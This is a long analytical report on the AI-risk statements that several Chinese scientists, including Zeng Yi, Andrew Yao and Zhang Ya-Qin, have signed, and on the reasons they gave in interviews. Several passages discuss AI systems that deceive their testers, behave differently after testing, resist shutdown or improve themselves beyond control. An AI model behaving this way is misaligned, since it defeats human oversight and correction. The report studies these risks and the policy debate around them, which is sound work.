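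It is unclear whether Zeng signed the call for a prohibition. He discussed it in February 2026 with Peng Fei, a commentator at People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carries the interview in English under the headline "Better slow than sorry". The editor's note says that "some scientists" have supported the open letter and introduces Zeng as a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, without calling him a signatory. In 2023, by contrast, Wenhui Bao named him as a signatory of the pause letter before asking him to defend it. Zeng's support for the prohibition in the interview is good evidence of his opinion, but it does not show that he signed the letter.

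MIRI's July 2026 memo does not mention Zeng signing the superintelligence statement, but this does not prove that he didn't sign it. The memo lists his signatures on the pause letter and the extinction statement, and a signature on the superintelligence statement would also have suited its argument. But it also leaves out the red lines call, which he certainly signed.

There is even less evidence about Xue. The institute's newsletter, its launch announcement and the Korean report all omit him, and there is no sign that he has endorsed a prohibition. The list is so long that he could have signed it without attracting attention. An entry on the full list or a statement from either man would settle the question.

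### The four statements compared

The table combines the two years. "Signed" means that the organisers list or name the person, or that the person has confirmed signing. For Zhang Ya-Qin and the superintelligence statement, it means that the press named him when the list came out. "Unclear" means there is some reason to think the person signed but no confirmation. "Not found" means only that there is no evidence of a signature.

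| Person | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Red lines call | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | signed | signed | signed | unclear |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | not found | signed | signed | signed |
| Andrew Yao | not found | not found | signed | signed |
| Zhan Xianyuan | not found | signed | signed | not found |
| Cai Hengjin | signed | signed | not found | not found |
| Huang Tiejun | unclear | not found | signed | not found |
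| Xue Lan | not found | not found | signed | not found |
| Liang Zheng | not found | not found | signed | not found |
| Tang Jie | not found | not found | signed | not found |
| Zhang Yizhe | signed | not found | not found | not found |
| Jia Xiaoxuan | signed | not found | not found | not found |
| Liu Hao | signed | not found | not found | not found |
| Ilya Vinnikov | signed | not found | not found | not found |
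| Zhang Jianyi | not found | signed | not found | not found |
| *Zhang Peng (company executive)* | not found | not found | not found | signed |
| *Brian Tse (head of a safety organisation)* | not found | signed | signed | not found |

The last two rows are in italics because neither man is a scientist in the sense used here, and the counts below exclude them. Tang is also a company founder, but he is included because he is a professor.

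Fourteen scientists and scholars have signed at least one of the four statements. Five have signed more than one. Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin have each signed three, and Yao, Zhan and Cai have each signed two. Huang would be the sixth if he did sign the pause letter. Nobody is known to have signed all four, but Zeng would be confirmed as having done so if his signature on the superintelligence statement were confirmed.

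The red lines call has the most Chinese scientists, with eight. The pause letter has six or seven, the extinction statement has five, and the superintelligence statement has two, both of whom had signed the red lines call a month earlier. Part of the difference is that Chinese professors are much easier to find on the red lines list because it is short.

Three people signed a milder request and later a stronger one. Zhang Ya-Qin is the clearest case, since he signed the extinction statement in 2023, then the red lines call, and then the superintelligence statement. Zhan signed the first two. Yao signed the red lines call and, a month later, the superintelligence statement, which calls for a prohibition. A month is too short to suggest that he had changed his mind.

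Even Zhang Ya-Qin may not have changed his mind. He could have signed the pause letter in March 2023 and there is no evidence that he did, so he may have become more willing to support restrictions. But he may also have found the prohibition easier to sign because, unlike the pause, it did not require his institute's industry partners to halt their current work.

Zeng does not fit this pattern, because he started with one of the strongest requests, a pause. The later red lines call was in line with his earlier statements. Huang may have taken a similar path, if the account of his signature in 2023 is correct.

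Cai, Zhang Yizhe, Jia, Liu, Vinnikov and Zhang Jianyi signed in 2023 but do not appear in the evidence for 2025. Their absence does not show that they had lost interest. The red lines organisers were selective and may never have approached a neurobiologist in Shanghai or an associate professor in Nanjing. Any of the six could have signed the superintelligence statement online without a newspaper reporting it. Cai, the most alarmed of them in 2023, is the most likely to have done so.

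The six also include all the mainland signatories outside Beijing, who were in Wuhan, Nanjing, Hangzhou and Shanghai. In 2025 every mainland scientist known to have signed worked in Beijing, most of them at one university. The Chinese signatories of 2025 were more eminent and better connected than those of the pause letter, but the 2025 lists are weaker evidence of what scientists elsewhere in the country thought.

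## What reasons has Zeng Yi given Chinese readers for signing?

Zeng Yi has argued for caution in two interviews with Chinese newspapers. In May 2023, in an interview about a letter he had signed, he told Wenhui Bao that a pause was necessary because companies were rushing ahead with generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) before anyone was ready for the consequences. In January 2026 he told People's Daily that superintelligence might have goals at odds with human values, and that present methods would probably fail to prevent this. It is unclear whether he signed the superintelligence statement, and he does not mention it in the English excerpts of the second interview.

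### The 2023 interview

Wenhui Bao ran the interview shortly after Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Shen asked Zeng why he considered a six-month pause necessary and what he thought of Hinton's warning.

Zeng first argued that large generative models were developing so fast that a potential risk could become an actual one within weeks, and that irresponsible development or use could soon do society serious harm. He said AI companies were all investing in large models, but few talked about how to guard against the risks. In his view, people were not yet prepared, and the experiments had already begun "too early and too aggressively". He therefore wanted a six-month pause to think and to deal with some of the risks.

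He called the six months "only a proposal" and a period worth trying, and said that any progress would be better than no preparation. But he did not believe six months would be enough to think the risks through and guard against them. His view is consistent with the letter, which asks for "at least" six months.

Zeng also said that AI was as important a problem as climate change and might be more urgent. Shen reported in a longer article on the same page that Hinton had just made almost the same comparison. Hinton said that people know how to respond to climate change, for example by cutting emissions, but nobody knows where to start with AI. The two men differed on the remedy. Hinton had said nothing when the pause letter came out, and he considered stopping AI development naive. By October 2025 he had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause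 group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

The harms Zeng described were mostly social. He said generative AI could fabricate information so well that people could no longer believe what they saw and heard, which was destroying trust. In the longer run, it was blurring the boundary between people and machines. Organisations in many fields were already trying to replace people with AI, which in his view gave a tool responsibilities it could not bear. He said AI could help people make decisions but should not decide for them, because it is not alive and cannot take responsibility for the result.

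Shen then asked whether people could keep AI as a tool for ever. Zeng replied that they had no choice but to try their hardest, using safety frameworks, testing, responsible deployment and new laws. He complained that AI mainly served education and health, where the profits were clearest, and did very little to help with climate change, biodiversity or fairness. He also wanted cities to keep some places where nobody needed to use AI. He advised parents anxious to introduce their children to AI early to choose psychology and philosophy instead.

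Zeng did not mention human extinction in the interview. Eighteen days later, the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction, which he had signed. Wenhui Bao's readers would have had little reason to expect this, because Shen's longer article also played the subject down. Shen concluded that the pause letter's signatories feared AI would empty human life of meaning and damage human relationships, not that it would overtake human intelligence. This reading is selective, because two of the letter's questions, which Shen had paraphrased just before, are whether to build non-human minds that might replace people and whether to risk losing control of civilisation.

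### Machines that only seem intelligent

On the same newspaper page, Zeng said that large models perform "information processing that looks intelligent" and have nothing to do with the nature of intelligence. If a user tells a chatbot "I am unhappy" and it asks how it can cheer the user up, it has only found connections between pieces of text, even though it seems to understand the emotion. Zeng said that a large model has no concept of "I", and that without a self it cannot tell itself from others, put itself in another person's place or feel empathy.

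The Future of Life Institute's pause letter describes the same systems very differently. It opens with a warning about "human-competitive intelligence" and also refers to ever more powerful "digital minds" that even their creators cannot understand or reliably control (quoted in Murray, 2023). Someone with Zeng's opinion of large models could object to both phrases.

But Zeng's reasons for a pause do not depend on machines having minds. A system can produce convincing fakes without understanding them. Its lack of understanding is part of the danger, because people may hand decisions to something that only sounds knowledgeable. Yoshua Bengio, one of the letter's best-known signatories, raised a similar concern when explaining why he signed. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he pointed out that the newest systems could trick people into believing they were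 talking to a human being.

Zeng's reasons support the letter's proposed pause less well, because most of the harms he described would have continued during it. The pause would not have affected products already on the market, which could produce fake news and which employers could use to replace human judgement.

A pause could only have delayed the next, stronger generation of models. Zeng's point about speed supports such a delay. If new risks become real within weeks and regulators need months or years to respond, regulators fall further behind with each new generation. That is a good argument for going more slowly, whether or not the machines understand anything, but it does not explain why developers should slow the training of models rather than their release.

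### The 2026 interview

On 9 January 2026, People's Daily published Zeng's conversation with its commentator Peng Fei, headlined *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why is the whole world paying attention to superintelligence?"). Peng began by recalling how fast AI had developed in 2025 and how enthusiastically people talked about artificial general intelligence. China Daily published excerpts in English five weeks later.

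In the excerpts, Zeng first distinguishes artificial general intelligence from superintelligence. He calls general intelligence an "information processing tool" that approaches or equals human intelligence, and he thinks it has good prospects. Superintelligence, he says, would surpass people in every respect and be more like a living thing. It would develop its own consciousness, and people would often be unable to understand its thoughts and actions, which would make it harder to control. He says people can hope for a "superaltruistic" system, but it might turn out to be "super-malevolent".

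This definition is narrower than the one in the superintelligence statement, which does not mention consciousness. Zeng's main worry also applies to a system that meets the statement's definition without being conscious. He argues that if its goals differed even slightly from human values, its great abilities could turn that small difference into a catastrophe.

Zeng also expects a current method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to be ineffective for superintelligence. In this method, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people rate highly. The excerpts do not give his reason, but his earlier point suggests it may be that people cannot reliably rate behaviour they do not understand. His ideal is a system that develops moral intuition, empathy and altruism on its own, so that it is moral and does not merely follow rules imposed from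 outside.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepted that a superintelligence could surpass people in moral thinking, but he left it to the designers to specify its original motivations and considered it crucial that these be friendly to humans. Zeng instead hopes the system will acquire such motives by itself. He does not explain in the excerpts how developers would bring this about or check that it had happened.

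His practical requests are more conventional. He asks developers to put safety first, look for as many hazards as possible and keep safeguards even if they make a model less capable. He wants governments to create an effective international institution for AI, and he says the countries with the most advanced technology have a special duty to prevent "reckless development of superintelligence in the absence of rules".

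Zeng does not ask for a prohibition anywhere in the excerpts. His closing advice is to "slow down a bit". Someone could agree with all his requests and still want to build superintelligence carefully under international rules, which the statement would forbid until its conditions were met. The interview therefore shows only that he shares the concerns behind the statement.

Zeng also addresses the fear that a cautious country will fall behind. He says a single country might build the first superintelligence without help, but making it safe for all of humanity requires cooperation. He warns against turning AI into an "arms race" and against seeking quick success at the risk of irreversible harm. This reply is persuasive if nobody can control a superintelligence, because the country that builds it first would then gain nothing.

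It does not address what a government should do if a rival refuses to slow down or believes it can keep control. Nicolas Miailhe, who founded The Future Society, one of the organisers of the red lines call, discussed this problem in a Chinese interview in October 2026 (Zhang Yong, 2026, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, "Miailhe: if AI had a 20% chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"). In his view, other countries have little incentive to slow down if even one rejects limits. He proposes that China and the United States agree on what neither should do and make sure that both comply. Zeng also favours international coordination, through a new institution, but that would take time to build, and he offers no advice for the meantime.

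### What changed between the interviews

Zeng's basic complaint in both interviews is that developers are adding capability faster than safety. In 2023 he said that each advance in the technology required an advance in ethics and safety. In 2026 he wanted safety to be in the "genes" of superintelligence. He blamed competition between companies in the first interview and between countries in the second.

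He has also remained interested in how AI could help the wider world. The Yenching Academy of Peking University reported that he lectured at the university on *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* on 5 November 2025, two weeks after the superintelligence statement launched. The topic echoes his complaint in 2023 that AI was doing too little about global problems.

Zeng has reversed himself most clearly on disinformation. In 2023 one of his main examples of harm was the loss of trust caused by fakes, which he called an unprecedented challenge to society. In 2026 he described disinformation and privacy leaks as typical security issues that developers could deal with effectively by repeatedly attacking their own models, fixing the weaknesses and retesting. He now reserves the word "unprecedented" for superintelligence. He used to emphasise the danger of people misusing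 AI and of society being unprepared for it, and now emphasises the danger of a system that nobody can show to be safe. He no longer says much about social effects, although the signatories of the 2025 statement also warned of economic upheaval and threats to civil liberties, according to The Decoder.

Zeng's statements about AI in 2023 and 2026 are more consistent than they look, because they concern different systems. In 2023 he said existing models had no self and therefore no empathy. In 2026 he was talking about a future system that might have a self. He fears such a system because it could pursue its own goals, but he also pins his hopes on it because, on his theory, only something with a self could feel empathy. He does not explain in either interview how a text-processing tool would become such a being.

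The two newspapers also asked him about different things, Shen about a pause on models like GPT-4 and Peng about superintelligence. His speeches abroad suggest that the change of emphasis reflects the questions more than a change of mind.

### What he has told foreign audiences

On 18 July 2023, two months after the Wenhui Bao interview, Zeng told the United Nations Security Council in New York again that current AI seems intelligent without real understanding, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a UN summary of the meeting. He said such systems "cannot be trusted as responsible agents that can help humans to make decisions". This sounds stricter than his remark in Shanghai that AI may assist human decisions, but in both places he objected to treating a tool as if it could bear responsibility.

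He then warned that AI would carry a risk of extinction in both the near and the long term, a warning he had not given in Shanghai. He saw a near-term risk because people had found no way to protect themselves from "AI's utilization of human weakness". This helps explain how he could call current AI unintelligent and still consider it extremely dangerous, since a system can exploit people's weaknesses without understanding them. For the long term, MIRI quotes him as saying that people had not given superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that doing so might take decades.

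By July 2023 Zeng already held both the view he gave Wenhui Bao and the one he later gave People's Daily. The next day the Chinese newspaper Global Times published his text for the Council, but in English. Chinese readers could find the same warning in their own language in July 2026, when he said at the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction had always existed, and that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) put the warning in its headline, *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). By then he held a chair at Renmin University in Beijing and still headed Beijing-AISI. Whatever his reason for not mentioning extinction in May 2023, he now discusses it with Chinese audiences too.

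On 29 April 2026 Zeng joined US senator Bernie Sanders on a panel about the existential threat of AI and the need for international cooperation. He said that "we do not have scientific evidence", or any practical way, to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk to humans. He says much the same, less bluntly, in the People's Daily excerpts, where he expects one particular method to fail and speaks of an "irreversible and perilous situation" without using the word extinction.

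The People's Daily excerpts also contain praise for China's official proposals on AI governance. But Zeng uses official language abroad as well. In his text for the Security Council, *AI for the good of international peace and security*, Zeng (2023) called for the United Nations to play "a central role" and spoke of "a shared future for all", which echoes a slogan Chinese diplomats favour.

MIRI's quotations probably make Zeng sound somewhat more alarmed than he is. Its staff compiled them to demonstrate Chinese concern about AI and had good reason to choose the starkest lines. In one, from a March 2024 interview, Zeng said that a superintelligence would see humans "as humans see ants". He then said that "many people believe" superintelligence would compete with people for resources and endanger their survival, but he did not say there that he agreed. His warning to the Security Council is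 better sourced, because the United Nations recorded it independently.

### Does a lack of evidence for safety justify waiting?

Zeng's remark on the Sanders panel contains the central argument for prohibiting superintelligence, which is that a mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible, nobody knows how to prevent one, and developers should therefore wait until somebody does. He does not require absolute proof of safety, which no technology could provide, only that superintelligence be "safe enough".

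Other dangerous industries work in roughly this way. Miailhe points out in Zhang Yong's article that aviation, medicine and nuclear power accept only risks far below 1%, in some cases as low as 0.001%, while Hinton, Bengio and other leading figures have put the risk of catastrophe from AI at around 20%. The comparison is a good reason to make developers demonstrate safety before they build, as aircraft makers must before their planes carry passengers. The percentages are hard to compare, though, because engineers can estimate the risk of flying from tests and accident records, while the 20% is a judgement about something that has never happened.

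Besides the lack of evidence that AI is safe, Zeng gives two reasons for delay: the harm might be irreversible, and the main existing method will probably fail. Lack of evidence alone would be a poor reason, because inventors can rarely show in advance that something new is harmless. Zeng's point about irreversible harm resembles the precautionary principle, which Bengio cited when he signed the pause letter and which holds that people should guard against a grave danger without waiting to be certain of it. The other point concerns a known weakness, so it would lose its force if researchers found a method that worked.

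Waiting also has drawbacks. City Journal's *Should We Pause AI?*, part of the 2023 debate, warns that overly dire predictions could halt a technology with immense potential. Bostrom expected superintelligence to bring explosive progress in every field of science, so if it were delayed by decades, many people could die whom better medicine would have saved. The prohibition would allow work on less powerful AI to continue, which reduces this loss but does not remove it.

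Waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by more than people lose by waiting. The lack of any method for keeping superintelligence safe suggests that the probability of catastrophe may be high if developers go ahead now, but it does not show that waiting would lower that probability. If nobody finds a better method during the delay, the probability stays the same, and people gain only the extra years before the danger arrives.

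The argument therefore depends on what researchers do with the time. Miailhe worries that companies may use research into how models work to make them more powerful before they use it to make them safer. Zeng wanted the 2023 pause to be used for work on the risks, and a prohibition would need the same purpose to do much good.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) raises a different objection, that researchers have limited resources and should deal with more urgent harms first. Zeng's 2023 interview was largely about such harms. His later confidence that developers can handle them may be too optimistic, and the excerpts include no evidence for it. But the objection is mainly about how to divide research money, and a government could prohibit superintelligence without taking money from work on disinformation.

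Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* makes the simpler objection that "you can't ban something that doesn't exist." Taken literally, this is wrong, because a rule against building something is most useful before anyone has built it. But a ban does raise a related problem. Nobody can test a superintelligence that nobody is allowed to build, so the evidence of safety would have to come from weaker systems, and Zeng expects the main method used on those to fail on stronger ones. His ideal of a machine with its own morality would be especially hard to verify, since a system that only pretended to have morals could pass the same tests. Anyone who accepts his argument should expect a prohibition to last a long time.

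## What have the other signatories said in Chinese?

Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Huang Tiejun and Xue Lan, like Zeng Yi, have spoken to Chinese audiences about the dangers of AI, but mostly in general terms. Of the four, only Huang is known to have discussed one of the statements, when he defended the pause letter in mid-2025. The others' general remarks show which requests they had reason to support, but not why they signed.

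### Andrew Yao

On 23 June 2025, Yao gave the first talk at a forum on AI ethics at Tsinghua. Li Qiang (2025) covered it for China Youth Daily in *我在AI论坛打瞌睡会错过未来吗* ("Will I miss the future if I doze off at an AI forum?"). Yao asked whether people could still control general AI as its abilities grew. He said that many problems of the AI age were old ones made worse. Weapons had long made people fear for their survival, he said, and AI was "more dangerous and harder to deal with" (更危险、更难对付).

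Yao described two ways AI might cause a catastrophe. One was misuse in biology. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, had won its makers a Nobel Prize, but similar advances could help somebody create "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. The other was loss of control. Yao said AI systems were becoming more like people, and some had already shown that they could deceive (骗人) and had insight into human nature. The hard question was how to control them once they equalled or surpassed people, which he did not think had happened yet. He said current models were not "brazen" (嚣张) enough to destroy the world, but in the long run people had to keep the matter under control.

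Yao wanted researchers to work on alignment (making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want) and on ways to measure it. He suggested two approaches. The first uses game theory, the mathematics of how parties with different interests interact, to align AI's behaviour with human interests. The second, which he considered surer and more thorough, is to design general AI that is provably safe, with every step meeting a mathematical standard of safety. Under this approach, he said, nobody should build any system that might go wrong ("凡是有可能出问题的系统大家都不要做").

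A month later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao gave a related reason to the business news outlet Yicai. *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) reports in English that he said general AI lacks the "theoretical guarantees" of traditional algorithm design. In Yao's own field, a computer scientist who writes an algorithm for finding the shortest route can prove that it will succeed on every possible map, and often how many steps it will need. The developers of a language model instead adjust billions of numbers until the model does well on a huge set of examples. They can test it on many more, but success on those doesn't prove that it will succeed on the next one.

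Deception makes this lack more serious. Engineers rely on tests for many things they cannot prove, and this works for something like a bridge because it behaves the same whether or not anyone is inspecting it. A model that can deceive might pass its tests and behave differently afterwards. A proof covering all of its behaviour would not have this weakness.

But the proof would be only as good as its definition of safety. Another speaker at the forum, the philosopher Zhao Tingyang, asked whether AI should be aligned with people at all, since people had done all the evil on Earth and an AI that imitated them might become dangerous. His objection applies mainly to Yao's first approach, which puts human interests first, but also to the second, because somebody would still have to define mathematically what the system must never do. People disagree about that, and Li's account does not include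 a method for writing the definition.

Yao was talking about general AI when he ruled out building anything that might go wrong. Applied to software in general, his rule would forbid nearly all of it. For general AI, the rule is close to the superintelligence statement that he signed four months later. It is stricter in one respect, because it requires a proof, and the scientific consensus that the statement requires could exist without one.

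He gave both the talk and the interview before he signed the two statements of 2025, so he cannot have been explaining his signatures in either. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that in the week of the interview he also signed a joint statement with Western scientists, which warned that future systems might deceive people and escape their control. He was therefore worried about loss of control before either campaign published its text, and probably needed little persuading to sign.

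Yao is still hopeful about AI, and told Yicai that people everywhere could live better as long as governments and developers handled safety well. In July 2026 China Newsweek reported on his latest appearances, at two forums, under the headline *知名院士，发出警醒* ("Well-known academician sounds a warning"). Yao's warning was that AI would keep raising the standard for publishing research, and that even Tsinghua and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology might fall behind if their staff and students adapted too slowly. He expected major breakthroughs in education within three to five years and wanted people and AI to work as a team. Both forums were about science and universities, so these remarks don't show that he has stopped worrying about safety.

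### Zhang Ya-Qin

Zhang has signed three of the four statements but, as far as is known, has not explained any of his signatures in Chinese. The fullest account of his views is an undated document on the website of his institute, Tsinghua AIR. It must be from 2024, because he mentions attending a safety meeting in Beijing "on 10 March this year".

In it, Zhang sorts the risks into three groups. The first concerns information. People had already used AI to impersonate Joe Biden and Donald Trump during the American presidential campaign. The second arises when AI moves into machines and living bodies, where it could do much more harm if criminals misuse it or nobody controls it. The third is existential risk (生存风险). Zhang says large models may bring risks "comparable to nuclear weapons and epidemics" (与核武器、流行病相当).

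These are the two comparisons in the extinction statement, which Zhang had signed the year before. His version is slightly stronger because it compares the risks directly. The Center for AI Safety's text compares only their priority, and somebody can agree to that while thinking the risk from AI is much smaller. Zhang describes in some detail two joint declarations from meetings he attended in 2023 and 2024, so his Chinese readers could learn that he had signed warnings about AI, but he does not mention the extinction statement.

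His proposals are more detailed than anything in the extinction statement:

- Most models would need little regulation, but the most advanced, such as OpenAI's video generator Sora, would need evaluation and limits on where people may use them.
- Developers would label AI-generated content, and every robot or software agent would have a person or company answerable for its mistakes.
- Companies building the most advanced models, state funds and research institutes would spend 10% of their investment on research into AI risk.
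- Systems above certain thresholds of capability would need compulsory registration, including copies and modified versions of open-source models.
- Governments would set clear red lines and cooperate on a fast shutdown procedure. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately.

Li writes that since 2023 many scientists have asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, so the 10% is modest by comparison. Zhang is more demanding about timing and rejects the common view among engineers that they should perfect the technology first and let the government regulate it later, because by then it may be too late.

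The shutdown rule would be hard to enforce for open-source models, which anyone can download and run on a private computer, and registration helps only with owners who register. Zhang's rule also takes effect after a system has crossed the line, so it would do little against a system that could resist being switched off. Preventing such a system from being built requires a limit on development.

Despite these warnings, Zhang is extremely enthusiastic about the industry. He compares the AI of the time to the internet in the early days of the Netscape browser and expects business opportunities at least 100 times larger than in the PC era. He thinks robots will outnumber people within ten years, and that in fifty or a hundred years people and machines might merge into a new form of life, making us "supermen" (超人) in some respects. He also looks forward to a "superintelligence" that surpasses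 any individual by combining the best of humanity's achievements.

This seems at odds with his later signing a call to prohibit superintelligence. That is partly a difference in terms, since a system could know more than any individual without meeting the statement's much broader definition. Zhang also wants AI that surpasses people to be kind (善良) and to share their values, and the prohibition need not be permanent, so he could support it as a condition for the future he hopes for. But he does not ask for a prohibition in the 2024 document, which proposes registration, red lines and shutdown. The document is good evidence of why he would sign the red lines call, but weaker evidence of why he would sign the superintelligence statement.

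In September 2024 his institute published something closer to a prohibition, the Chinese translation of a joint statement from a meeting in Venice that he had helped to convene. The headline was *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是"全球公共产品",全球合作刻不容缓* ("AI safety is a 'global public good' and global cooperation cannot wait"). The statement says countries should in the long run create an international regime to prevent models that could cause a global catastrophe. It also says developers should make a quantitative case for a system's safety that would convince scientists, as engineers do in other dangerous industries. If Zhang agreed with both points in 2024, the prohibition proposed in 2025 went only a little further.

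### Huang Tiejun

Huang wrote about machines surpassing people as early as 2015, in an article about a "superbrain". He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than humanity but admitted that it remained to be seen whether people would meet "angels or devils", according to Logogram. In 2024 he predicted that within twenty years AI could do everything people can do, orders of magnitude faster, and asked, "还要我们干什么?" ("What will be left for us to do?"). He distinguishes sudden dangers, such as the first atomic bomb, from gradual ones, such as pollution from chemical fertilisers, and the pause letter covers both. He counts the flood of poor AI-generated text as a gradual danger.

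In the 2025 interview, Huang defended the letter and said it was the reason OpenAI had still not released GPT-5. Logogram calls this implausible, with good reason. OpenAI had released several other major models since the letter, including o1, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. There were also many signs that the company was holding back the name GPT-5 because it feared a small improvement would disappoint people.

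GPT-5's release in August 2025 supports this explanation. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* describes GPT-5 as the best model available in most respects, but not a great leap over competing systems or OpenAI's own recent models. By then, OpenAI's customers had been using models stronger than GPT-4 for some time, and far more than the six months the letter had asked for had passed. Public concern after the letter may have made OpenAI somewhat more cautious, but Huang would need evidence from inside the company, not GPT-5's release date, to show that.

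Later in the same interview, somebody asked Huang whether pushing for both capability and safety was a contradiction. The Chinese word for contradiction, *máodùn* (矛盾), literally means "spear-shield". Huang answered that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp. Logogram gives his answer only as an English paraphrase, so his exact Chinese words are uncertain.

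The two positions are consistent if the pause was meant to gain time. In Huang's terms, writing safety rules during those six months would mean working on the shield while nobody sharpens the spear. Logogram similarly says that a six-month pause interrupts the sharpening but perhaps does not blunt the spear. Huang has also said that people should invest as much in dealing with risks as in development, though he doubted that they would.

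As a general principle, though, Huang's answer about shields counts against a pause. If strong defences are the right response to a powerful model, developers can keep building more powerful ones, and a letter asking them to stop is at best unnecessary. Huang gave no sign that he had changed his mind about the letter. He may have thought a short pause was right in 2023 and stronger defences were right in 2025, or he may not have noticed the tension.

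The metaphor also suits some dangers better than others. Better security software is a sensible shield against criminals who use AI to break into computer systems. But if people lost control of an AI system, they would need a shield against the system itself, which might be cleverer than they are. The Chinese word comes from an old story about a man who boasted that his spear could pierce any shield and his shield could stop any spear. A passer-by asked what would happen if he used one on the other, and he had no answer. Huang similarly needs to give some reason to expect that defences will improve at least as fast as the models. His own institute, BAAI, does not offer much support for this, since Logogram finds that it has not been a major producer of safety research.

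By June 2026 Huang seemed to have stopped believing that AI could be controlled. He spoke with Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, at BAAI's annual conference, and China Youth Daily published an account, *一场关于AI创新与未来的对话* ("A conversation about AI innovation and the future"). Asked how people could keep the risks within controllable limits and ensure that AI benefits humanity, Huang replied, "控制、确保这些词，都不现实" ("Words like 'control' and 'ensure' are unrealistic"). He expected a world of people and large numbers of AI agents, which would need new forms of agreement and cooperation. He said that agents are black boxes, but that people are too. He compared humanity and AI to parents and children, who quarrel but cannot be separated.

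The next day he told reporters that self-improving AI was "feasible but uncontrollable" (可行但不可控), though he did not want to exaggerate the danger, according to Zhidongxi's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026) ("A 70-minute in-depth conversation with Huang Tiejun"). He said AI needs electricity and people need food, so the two might coexist rationally. This is a weak reason for confidence, because people also need electricity, and an AI system that depends on them for power has a motive to secure its own supply.

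In the same interview, however, Huang said that nobody would let robots act as they pleased. He said their behaviour had to stay within rules, people could monitor everything they perceived and intended, and every step of their computation left room for correction. It is hard to see how a machine can be a black box and also have completely transparent intentions. He may have meant today's robots in one case and future agents in the other, but he did not say so.

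Nine months earlier Huang had signed the red lines call. Two of its organisers' examples of red lines, on unauthorised self-improvement and on systems that people cannot switch off, are meant to prevent much the same thing that he called "feasible but uncontrollable". That view gives him a strong reason to forbid such systems, but he proposes living with them. He could still support other red lines, such as keeping AI away from nuclear weapons.

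### Xue Lan

Xue treats AI as a question of government. On the Sanders panel of April 2026, where Zeng also spoke, Xue introduced himself as a lifelong student of science and technology policy, according to Tsinghua University's transcript. He is also an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, so he has to persuade officials too.

Xue (2025) comes closest to explaining his signature on the red lines call in *AI Governance Isn't Anti-Innovation; Global Cooperation Must Return*, which appeared in English on 4 September 2025, eighteen days before the call's launch. He argues that people who think it is too early for rules, because AI is still developing and regulation might hold it back, underestimate both the risks to society and the importance of governance. The article's opening argument doesn't mention the call, but anyone who holds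 this view and also wants international cooperation has good reason to sign a request for an agreement between governments.

He discussed limits on AI in Chinese in August 2026, in a television conversation with Yang Yudong, the editor-in-chief of Yicai. Yicai's *AI狂飙，如何踩住"刹车"？* (2026) ("AI is racing ahead: how do we apply the brakes?") summarises it. The conversation began by contrasting nuclear weapons, whose consequences people fully understand, with AI, about which much is unknown. The most alarming possibility was "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system repeatedly uses its new abilities to improve itself further, until nobody can control it. When Yang asked what kind of brake could work, Xue suggested red lines in the form of technical standards, similar to the international safety rules for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

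The summary mentions one statement that Xue signed, the 2024 appeal in the journal Science, and describes it as a call for "safety brakes" on AI. That appeal has much in common with the red lines call, so his reasons for signing it probably apply to both. After China and the United States agreed to hold talks on AI during Donald Trump's visit to China, Xue concluded that the world now had a consensus and was willing to act ("有共识了，也愿意了"), though working arrangements were still a long way off.

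This was generous, because a decision to talk is not an agreement on limits. According to the same summary, 61 countries signed a declaration at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, but Britain and the United States attended and did not sign. Xue answered that he still believed in "the rationality of human society", which had produced the United Nations after the Second World War. That precedent is discouraging for anyone who hopes to avoid a catastrophe, because the United Nations was founded only after one.

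The contrast at the start of the conversation points to a weakness in the nuclear comparison. Governments knew what nuclear weapons could do when they negotiated over them, and inspectors can look for uranium and the large plants that enrich it. Negotiators on AI would have to decide where the dangerous threshold lies before anyone has crossed it, and then detect software that is easy to copy. The comparison does show that rivals can accept common limits when they fear the same outcome. The Venice statement draws on the same history when it says that trusted methods of verification have made agreements possible in tense times.

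Xue also wants companies to help. In the 1990s, he said, competing chipmakers such as Samsung and Intel worked together on basic research and then competed over products. He hopes AI companies can develop common safety standards in the same way, and that they and governments can give up their "cat and mouse" relationship (猫鼠关系). The example supports joint research better than it supports red lines. Each chipmaker gained from the shared results, but a company that respects a limit on its models falls behind any rival that ignores it, which is why Xue needs governments as well.

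MIRI counts Xue, along with Zeng and Yao, among the Chinese experts who have voiced concern about AI's deadly potential. His worry about self-improving AI supports this, but he spends much of the Yicai conversation on institutions, education and fraud. He mentions a Hong Kong case in which criminals used AI-generated images of executives to trick an employee into transferring about 200 million Hong Kong dollars.

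### Which reasons support a prohibition?

The missing guarantees are the best argument for a prohibition, because the prohibition would end only once someone could show that superintelligence will be safe. Like Zeng's case for waiting, the argument also depends on the harm being irreversible, and Yao's concern with threats to human survival supplies that premise.

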